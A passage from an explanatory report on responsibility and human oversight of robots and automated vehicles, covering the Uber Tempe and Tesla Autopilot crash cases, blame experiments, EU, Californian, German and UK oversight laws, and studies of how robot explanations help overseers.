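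The city of Tempe also played a small part in the crash. Bricks on the central reservation formed what looked like a footpath next to where Herzberg crossed, and the city replaced them with rocks afterwards.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the company could have predicted that its software would sooner or later misjudge someone crossing in the middle of a block, though nobody could have predicted that it would take Herzberg for a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. The unpredictability that Matthias describes therefore applies to the details of the failure but not to the general danger.

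Many people contributed to the death in Tempe, and each could point to a safeguard that somebody else was meant to provide. The engineers could delay braking because an operator would be watching, and the managers could remove one operator because another remained. This makes it hard to blame any single employee, but Uber as a company made all of these decisions and could answer for them together.

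Uber also had safer options. When it resumed testing nine months later, it put two operators in each car again, monitored their gaze live, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped delaying its own system's emergency braking. It also lowered the top speed from 45 mph to 25. In a simulation, its newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Researchers had written for decades about the danger of relying on one person to watch a reliable machine, though the precautions may have been less obvious before the death than after it.

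A real gap in responsibility could arise if a company tests a robot thoroughly, an attentive overseer watches it, and it still does something harmful that no reasonable test would have revealed. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame. This also happens with simpler machines, such as when a brake fails because of an undetectable flaw in the metal. Learning machines may make such accidents more common, but victims can still receive compensation if the law requires someone to pay regardless of fault.

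### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over it. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts concentrated on the operators' or pilots' mistakes.

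The criminal case over Herzberg's death followed this pattern in some ways. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019), so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai County's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, and her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. She sent the question of charges against the operator back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

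Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left the offence "undesignated", so the court could later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should have put a second employee in the car, and that without one a crash was bound to happen eventually. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), and never faced charges.

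Whether Vasquez was in a moral crumple zone depends on how much control she had. She could take over at any moment by braking or turning the wheel, and an attentive person would probably have had time to do so. The show began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that trip doesn't explain why she put it on. After 73 earlier trips on the route, she may have come to expect that she would rarely need to intervene, but Uber had given her three weeks of training and told her not to use a phone. She therefore deserves some of the blame, even if the show was only playing in the background.

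Elish's idea better explains why Vasquez was the only one punished. Uber made her the last safeguard, gave her a task that people do badly, and didn't check whether she was doing it. An operator can deserve blame and still take some that belongs to the company. Her guilty plea didn't settle how much blame each deserved, because without a trial no jury heard the evidence about Uber.

If a child had been hurt, the remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin would be a clearer example than Vasquez, because that agent had much less control.

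### Meaningful human control

While Matthias and Elish focus mostly on blame after something has gone wrong, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what has to be in place beforehand. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) takes its title from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people agreed that humans should keep meaningful control but disagreed about what that meant. The paper proposes two conditions, which apply to the people and the machine together.

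**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If people want a car to avoid pedestrians, the car has to behave differently when a pedestrian is in front of it.

**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

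Under this definition, having a stop button does not guarantee that a person has meaningful control. The definition also does not require a person to operate the system directly, so an automatic brake that reliably protects pedestrians can be under meaningful control.

The Uber car failed to track the most important reason to slow down. Its software detected something in or near the road for more than four seconds without slowing the car. Once it detected the emergency, it responded in line with the engineers' wish to avoid needless hard braking. That is a legitimate reason, because sudden braking can also cause a crash, but it should count for less than a person's life. An attentive operator would have made up for this failure, so the car and operator together could have met the condition. They didn't on that trip, and nothing in the car checked whether the operator was watching.

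The result for tracing is more mixed. Vasquez had learned about the car's limits and knew what her job was, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. It is harder to find anyone at Uber who understood the combined risk. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Someone who considered the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system and the missing second operator together would have realised that the car had almost no protection left when the remaining operator looked away.

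A company can apply these conditions before anyone gets hurt, which makes them more useful to a designer than a theory of blame. But someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the machine must respond to them, since no system does so every time. A company could also meet the tracing condition on paper by training one employee and naming them as responsible. If that employee can't change the design or the staffing, they become another moral crumple zone.

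### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury reached a different result in a similar case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

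On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, made up of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. The jury put Tesla's share at 33%, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. This was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to the law firm WSHB, which wrote about the case from the defence side.

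Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, several groups supported it:

- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment.
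- A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.
- The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked the court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive part to three times the compensation.

In September, the victims' side answered that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

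In both crashes, a person who was supposed to watch the road looked away, and the company's system depended on that person watching. Criminal and civil cases assign blame differently, so the different outcomes don't show that courts became tougher on companies between 2019 and 2025. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a crime and needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury needs less proof and can divide responsibility by percentages. Because Uber settled, no jury divided the responsibility for Herzberg's death. Drivers of partly automated cars can also face criminal charges. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a man with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people.

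Vasquez and McGee also knew different things about their cars. Vasquez was a trained employee who had learned about her car's weaknesses. McGee was a customer whose beliefs about Autopilot depended partly on what Tesla had told him. If Tesla misled him, he understood the risk less accurately, and Tesla contributed to his mistake. That would justify moving some of the blame to the company, though he didn't need to know anything about Autopilot to know that drivers should look at the road.

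### Whom do people blame in experiments?

Faas and colleagues tested how the choices available to an overseer affect how responsible they feel. They recruited people online and analysed the answers of 274, who each watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

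People with only one available action chose correctly more often than the others. This is unsurprising, because in the first nine rounds the AI always left the right action available, so they only had to accept it. People with two available actions did no better than those with six, so removing most of the wrong actions didn't help when one remained.

In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible. Those with two, four or six available actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt, but those with only one felt less responsible. The one-action group also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it, which matches the two conditions of responsibility.

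The paper is inconsistent about whether judgements of the AI's responsibility differed between groups. Its abstract says they did not, but its results report a significant difference between people with one action and people with six, without making the direction clear. Judgements of the developer did not differ significantly, so people with one action, who felt less responsible themselves, do not seem to have held the developer more responsible.

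The last round also shows that such feelings can be unreliable. People with a choice felt more responsible for the crash, even though nobody could have prevented it, whether they had one option or six. A company could therefore make its overseers feel responsible by giving them buttons that don't help. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. The option to reject every action, which participants used in fewer than 2% of decisions, was probably also a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

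The participants were not professional overseers, and no real drone crashed. The researchers also didn't ask about the overseer's employer, though in Tempe the employer had made some of the most important decisions.

People judging someone else's accident also consider who seems to be in control. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* describes a study in which 164 people read about workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. They usually blamed the human if the human was operating the robot, and the robot if it was autonomous and the human only monitored it. By that standard, most people would have blamed the Uber car and not Vasquez, though it's unclear from the summary whether the human monitors had done anything wrong, as Vasquez had.

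In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on whichever had made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than when it alone made the same mistake. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that national safety laws might be needed.

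In both cases in this section, a person and a machine allegedly made mistakes, and the person received more of the blame. This fits the finding of Awad and colleagues, but two cases are weak evidence, and we can infer little from a guilty plea about what a jury would have thought. The Miami jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million as punishment, which does not look lenient.

Experiments like these can help predict whom a jury or the public will blame, and whether overseers will accept responsibility for their work. They can't establish who ought to be blamed, because most people may be wrong or may not know the facts that matter. Someone who hears only that a woman was watching television in a self-driving car will probably judge her more harshly than someone who also knows that Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking. Blaming the robot is also a problem because it can't compensate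 the victim's family or change how a company staffs its cars.

The results are still relevant to the moral question when they show that people's judgements depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the number of useless buttons on a screen. Blaming the machine less merely because a human also made a mistake is probably another example, since the machine's fault is just as dangerous either way. An investigator can correct for this by asking what each party did and knew before dividing the blame, and by examining the company's decisions even when the operator has admitted a mistake.

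## What do laws require of the people and companies that oversee robots?

Legislators can assign duties before a robot hurts someone, while courts decide who is to blame afterward. Some laws require that a person can understand the robot and stop it. Others hold a company responsible for what the robot does, even if a human overseer also made a mistake. Still others keep a robot off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. Most legal systems combine these approaches, but they differ in how much they require of the overseer.

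### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The article applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as it stood in July 2026, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. It must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

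The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example with a bone-milling robot |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | The surgeon knows that a marker on the bone can shift, and can check whether it has |
| 4(b) | Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output | The surgeon checks the position even though the last 200 cavities were right |
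| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The surgeon knows what the "bone remaining" display measures and what it only estimates |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The surgeon rejects the proposed implant position or mills by hand |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The stop button halts the cutter without leaving it pressed against a nerve |

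The words "safe state" in the last clause matter for robots because a button that cuts the power to a humanoid robot stops it but also makes it fall over.

Article 14 also requires two people to confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition. It has no such rule for robots, although a second opinion might have prevented the mistake about the school bus in Austin.

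These duties fall on the maker and the organisation that uses the system. A surgeon doesn't break Article 14 by missing a fault, but a hospital that gave the surgeon no training may have broken a related article on staff competence.

Clause 4(b) is probably the weakest. Research found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so a company can make its overseers aware of the bias without making them better at catching faults.

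### Which robots does Article 14 cover?

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that evaluates workers' performance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Products on the market by their applicable date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

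The Omnibus also removed machinery, including factory robots, from Article 14's direct coverage. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements, so makers of factory robots will probably face similar duties under that regulation. Road vehicles were already outside Article 14's direct coverage.

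Medical devices stay under the AI Act. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular duties where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well, and the Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Until it does, makers of surgical robots can't be sure how much of Article 14 will apply to them.

Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to welding robots or robotaxis. Among robots, it applies most clearly to those used in medicine, but a console robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements may contain no AI, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it either.

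### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 calls for effective oversight without defining it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition with four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button gives no such power.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
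- Self-control: the overseer can decide what to do and carry it out. An exhausted person may lack self-control, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for preventing the harm. These three conditions closely resemble the conditions for blame in the previous section, so an employer who withholds the means to oversee a robot also weakens the case for blaming the overseer.

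The Tempe crash shows why it is useful to distinguish self-control from intentions. If monotony had weakened Vasquez's attention, she lacked self-control, and Uber should have changed the job. If she chose to watch a show, her intentions were at fault. If she was reading work messages, as her lawyers said, then two tasks from the same employer were in conflict.

Clauses 4(d) and 4(e) give overseers causal power and support their self-control. Clauses 4(a) and 4(c) give them epistemic access, and 4(b) concerns both epistemic access and self-control. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act about intentions, although its fines give companies a reason to want good oversight.

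They also point out that Article 14 requires overseers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. This is a serious omission for robots. If a marker shifts on a patient's bone, the milling robot receives the wrong position for the bone, but everything on the screen may still look right.

Their list of things that help or hinder oversight includes time pressure, exhaustion and poor job design, which Article 14 does not mention. Rules meant to make overseers accountable can also weaken oversight. For example, someone who has to write a report after every override may let a doubtful decision pass.

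Sterz and colleagues' definition is vague too. It requires "sufficient" power and knowledge, but they deliberately don't specify how much is sufficient, because this differs between a stop button in a factory and a university admissions system. A court would still have to decide how much is sufficient for each robot.

### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether a company complies.

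An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers miss most faults.

The alternative is an experiment in which researchers record whether overseers notice errors and intervene correctly while monitoring the system for a set time. It measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs expert staff, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after each software update or staff change.

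A company can say with about 95% confidence that its overseers catch more than 90% of faults if they catch 29 out of 29 in a test. At the rate used earlier, one fault in 10,000 decisions, 29 real faults would take about 100 eight-hour shifts to occur. The company would have to plant faults to finish sooner, but people detect frequent faults better than rare ones, so the overseers would probably do better in the test than in normal work.

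Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best available option. Small businesses without legal departments may avoid useful systems because they can't tell what the law requires.

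### California's rules of April 2026

California regulates the work of remote staff in more detail and places most of its requirements on the company. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains the rules and criticises several of them.

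**Remote staff.** In California, remote drivers and remote assistants need a valid driving licence. Remote drivers must have held theirs for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. The company must train its remote staff, tell the DMV who its assistants are, and describe which tasks it may give to remote drivers and when. The rules the DMV adopted for commercial service apply these requirements to deployed fleets as well as test vehicles.

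A foreign licence counts as valid, so staff can still work overseas. Both drivers and assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop, even though assistants otherwise only advise it.

The rules limit remote drivers of heavy vehicles to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift, but set no limit for remote drivers of robotaxis. A taxi driver in California may drive at most 12 hours in a 24-hour period without a six-hour break. Research on vigilance does not suggest that driving remotely is less tiring than driving from inside the vehicle.

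**Emergencies.** Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency crews. Someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The same limit applies to a voice link in the vehicle. San Francisco's dispatchers waited far longer during the power cut, but they made so few calls that a separately staffed line could probably have met the new limit. The 30-second rule sets no deadline for moving the vehicle.

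Emergency officials can also order driverless vehicles out of an area. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of receiving the order. The two minutes seem to apply to sending the instruction, since a vehicle stuck in traffic may need much longer to get out. A company whose vehicles stay in the area or enter it may face restrictions on its permit.

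**Traffic violations.** Police can cite the company even when the vehicle has no human driver, according to *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026). The officer leaves a notice in the vehicle, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the driving could have injured someone.

The notice carries no set penalty, unlike a human driver's ticket. The California State Assembly briefing also notes that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and that it is unclear how they could check whether a notice arrived. The DMV therefore relies on the company to report its own violations. The DMV can now respond with measures short of suspending a permit, such as reducing the fleet, shortening its hours or banning driving in bad weather.

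**Immobilised vehicles.** Companies must report when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it, in person or remotely. The report covers how long the vehicle was stopped, what staff tried, whether it blocked an emergency crew and whether other vehicles from the same company were stuck at the same time.

This definition would cover at most about 60 of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut, because by Waymo's account the cars drove on by themselves after the rest. It would also exclude a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes while waiting for advice and then drives away. The rules also don't appear to require companies to report how often remote assistants intervene, which Senator Markey had asked for.

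### Germany and the United Kingdom

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed level 4 vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available for each one. The supervisor must be a human but doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. When the vehicle can't continue, it proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor assesses and can approve. The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

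German law also requires the vehicle to refuse a supervisor's manoeuvre if it would endanger people, and to stop safely instead. American companies describe a similar safeguard, but as a feature of their own design. The safeguard works only if the vehicle can detect the danger itself, as the Austin case shows. Under German law, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties and must insure both the supervisor and the vehicle.

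The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly regulates companies. For each authorised vehicle, one company answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Companies can face fines and other orders, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime.

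The Act protects a person who sits in the driver's seat while an authorised system drives. This "user-in-charge" generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. The protection ends when the person takes control, or when the time for responding to a takeover request runs out. The person must stay fit to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

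The protection would not have helped McGee in the Tesla case, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road, so it could not qualify as self-driving. For cases like his, the Act instead makes it an offence to market a system in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself safely without their attention. The government planned to bring the full legal framework into force in the second half of 2027, so these protections are still largely untested.

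If a remote worker wrongly told a car to pass a school bus, the legal consequences would depend on the location. In California, police would issue their notice to the company. In Britain, the regulator could act against the licensed operator or the company responsible for the vehicle. In Germany, the supervisor could still be personally liable for negligence, which is presumably why the law requires insurance to cover supervisors.

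### What changes for an injured worker or patient?

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Like the directive it replaces, it requires makers to assess and reduce a machine's risks before selling it. Many will use standards such as ISO 10218 to show that they have done so. The regulation also adds a requirement that an independent body assess any machine with a safety function that relies on machine learning and can change its own behaviour.

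The Regulation also introduces the role of supervisor for autonomous mobile machines. The machine must send the supervisor enough information to follow its movements and must alert them to danger. The supervisor may control the machine remotely only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

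A driverless forklift like the one that killed the worker in the bottling plant would need such a function in Europe, though it might not have saved him from the automatic restart. A rule carried over from the old directive addresses automatic restarts more directly, allowing them only when they don't create a hazard.

Under EU law, manufacturers already had to compensate people injured by defective products, even without proof of negligence. The new Product Liability Directive confirms that software is a product and extends liability to defects that appear after the sale through updates the maker controls. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

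It also makes a case easier to prove. Suppose a surgical robot cuts in the wrong place, and the patient can't tell whether the software, a shifted marker or the surgeon was at fault. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can rebut this.

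Someone else's contribution to the harm also doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the robot was defective and the surgeon missed the error, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. In the Miami case, by comparison, the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. The European rule makes it harder for a company to use a robot's overseer as a moral crumple zone, at least for compensation.

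An injured worker gains the same rights against the robot's maker, but compensation can fall if the worker was also at fault, for example by ignoring the emergency stop. National law still governs claims against an employer, and a patient's claims against a hospital when the robot worked properly but the surgeon made a mistake. The Commission proposed another directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

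### What industry and critics say

Companies have mainly complained about overlap and uncertainty. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus moved machinery because makers of machinery with AI safety components could have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In California, the trucking site Carrier Atlas describes the new rules as a measured path forward, because many Californian companies had been testing heavy trucks in states such as Texas. It also says the rules are more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states.

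Companies that want to run driverless trucks in California must first complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. They must also argue, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, according to Inside Global Tech. In 2023, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept driverless heavy trucks off the state's roads, Insurance Journal reports.

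Critics of Article 14 doubt that human oversight works well enough to rely on. Sterz and colleagues discuss a review of 41 policy documents by the policy researcher Ben Green, who wants evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a related objection that people don't always judge a system's decisions well, partly because they can't always see how it reached them.

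The research on complacency and rare faults supports this criticism, at least for robots that seldom fail. There is still reason to require an overseer, since a surgeon who sometimes stops a robot too late is better off than one who can't stop it at all. But the research gives legislators a reason to combine oversight duties with company liability and safety checks before sale, so that a victim's protection doesn't depend on one person's attention.

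| Law | Overseer | Company or organisation using the robot | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties (for AI in medical devices, from August 2028) | Monitors, interprets, overrides and stops the system, as the employer assigns | Assigns competent, trained staff with authority and support | Designs the system so that people can oversee it |
| California's 2026 rules | Holds a licence; can immobilise the vehicle; follows emergency crews' instructions | Trains staff, answers crews in 30 seconds, directs vehicles out of emergency zones, passes on violation notices and reports immobilised vehicles | Usually the same company; completes test miles and a safety case |
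| German Road Traffic Act | Assesses manoeuvres, switches off automated driving when necessary and contacts passengers | Maintains and insures the vehicle; makes sure a supervisor is available | Builds a vehicle that refuses dangerous instructions and stops safely |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (full start planned for 2027) | In the driver's seat: stays fit to drive and responds to takeover requests | Holds a licence for journeys with nobody in charge, and deals with problems | Usually the company that answers for how the vehicle drives; gives the regulator honest safety information |
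| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Supervises autonomous mobile machines within set limits | Mostly covered by separate workplace safety law | Reduces risks before sale; provides the supervisory function |
| EU Product Liability Directive (products sold from December 2026) | No duties | Mostly covered by national law | Compensates people injured by defects; discloses evidence when a court orders it |

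## What should a robot explain, to whom and when?

The EU's AI Act requires that overseers can understand the systems they watch, and a robot could help them by explaining itself. But people need different facts and have different amounts of time, so an explanation that suits one person may be useless to another.

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital corridor stops suddenly. Its laser scanner has picked up a reflection from a steel trolley, and its software has classified the reflection as a person. A porter pushing a bed behind the robot can't stop in time. The bed hits the robot, injuring the patient's foot.

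| Who | Time available | What the person needs to know | A useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer at a desk | Seconds | What to check and what to do | "Laser detects a person, camera does not. Wait or continue?" |
| Porter or patient | A second or two | What the robot will do next | A brake light and a tone as the robot slows, then a steady light while it stands still |
| Accident investigator | Weeks or months | The order of events and the data behind each decision | Time-stamped sensor readings, the classification "person", the braking command and the software version |
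| Injured patient or regulator | Weeks to years | Why it happened, whether anyone could have prevented it, and what will change | A plain account that includes how often the robot had stopped for reflections before, and who knew |

The overseer's message ends with two clear choices, unlike the ambiguous question that a Waymo car sent about the school bus in Austin. The patient needs facts that the robot doesn't have, such as whether nurses had complained about earlier false stops, so the hospital and the manufacturer have to supply part of the explanation.

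Researchers have measured whether explanations help people act better and whether people feel better informed. The results often differ.

### Does an explanation help an overseer decide?

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had people search a simulated town with a robot scout. In each of three missions, the robot scanned eight buildings for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and declared each one safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

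The researchers analysed the results of 140 people, who each worked with one of six versions of the robot. Three versions were always right, and the other three had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so about one in six of their recommendations was wrong. Some versions gave only a recommendation, some added how confident they were (for example, 78%), and some added what each sensor had detected.

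Explanations made no significant difference with the reliable robot, but they helped a great deal with the faulty one.

| Faulty robot | Recommendation only | With confidence figure | With sensor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |

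These averages imply that people who got no explanation followed about 57% of the wrong recommendations and 78% of the correct ones. Those who saw a confidence figure followed about 28% of the wrong ones and 96% of the correct ones. The estimates are rough because people who died had to search some buildings again, but they suggest that the explanations helped people judge when to rely on the robot.

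The trust ratings are more worrying, because people who got explanations from the faulty robot trusted it nearly as much as others trusted the robot that was never wrong, which scored between 6.18 and 6.57. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty robot became more useful once people could tell when to doubt it. But over a longer period, such high trust might lead people to stop checking the robot, and three missions are too few to tell.

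People who saw only a confidence figure also said they understood how the robot made decisions. The figure helped them know when to put on the gear, because the robot's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed. But they couldn't tell from a percentage that the camera was broken, so they didn't know what to repair.

Explanations can also change what people do without changing how much they trust the robot. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, describes an experiment in which 72 people supervised a simulated firefighting robot. For each decision, such as whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue someone, the robot rated the moral sensitivity from 0 to 6. If the rating was above a threshold, the robot passed the decision to the person. Otherwise, it decided itself. The person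 could change who decided at any time.

Everyone worked with a less autonomous version (threshold 3.5) and a more autonomous one (threshold 5). One group saw only the rating and basic facts. Another also saw how much each fact, such as the temperature, had contributed to the rating. The third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People who saw the consequences overruled the robot significantly more often on who should decide. With the more autonomous version, they took over more often as decisions became more sensitive, while the other groups showed no such pattern. If people ought to make the sensitive decisions, this was an improvement. The explanations had no significant effect on trust or on a combined score for meaningful human control.

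Even so, when people worked with the more autonomous robot, they took over only 27% of the decisions that the researchers thought they should have. Only 53% of people noticed a difference between the two versions, though one gave people 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. The researchers also wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment, while a real robot would have to predict them and might be wrong. Verhagen also describes TEAMS, a firefighting robot for smoky buildings, where steering by camera is difficult. It proposes where to go next, explains why and drives there by itself.

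*Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022) found that explanations in a simulated rescue task improved people's situation awareness, including their grasp of what would happen next. But people didn't feel significantly more in control, so the benefit would not have shown up in a survey of feelings alone.

In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations leave the overseer in a passive role. They propose dividing the software into small parts that each do one easily understood task, and letting a person set the strategy and decide which parts to use. In railway control, for example, one part could list the trains that a disruption affects, while the controller chooses how to reroute them. This fits the evidence that people notice more when they make part of the decision,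 but Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system.

### Explaining a breakdown to whoever is nearby

When a robot gets stuck, the nearest person often has to help it, trained or not. The maintenance worker who wanted the Baxter robot to explain how to fix it was better prepared than most people in that situation. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what non-experts need to know to help. Their simulated robot had to move objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter.

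Participants first saw six failures without an explanation and tried to identify the cause and a solution for each. They then did the same for 12 more failures. One group still got no explanation, and the others got different amounts of information. If an object was hidden, for example, the shortest explanation was "Robot could not find the object." A fuller one added that the object was hidden from view. Some explanations also included the last action the robot had completed, such as scanning the objects in front of it.

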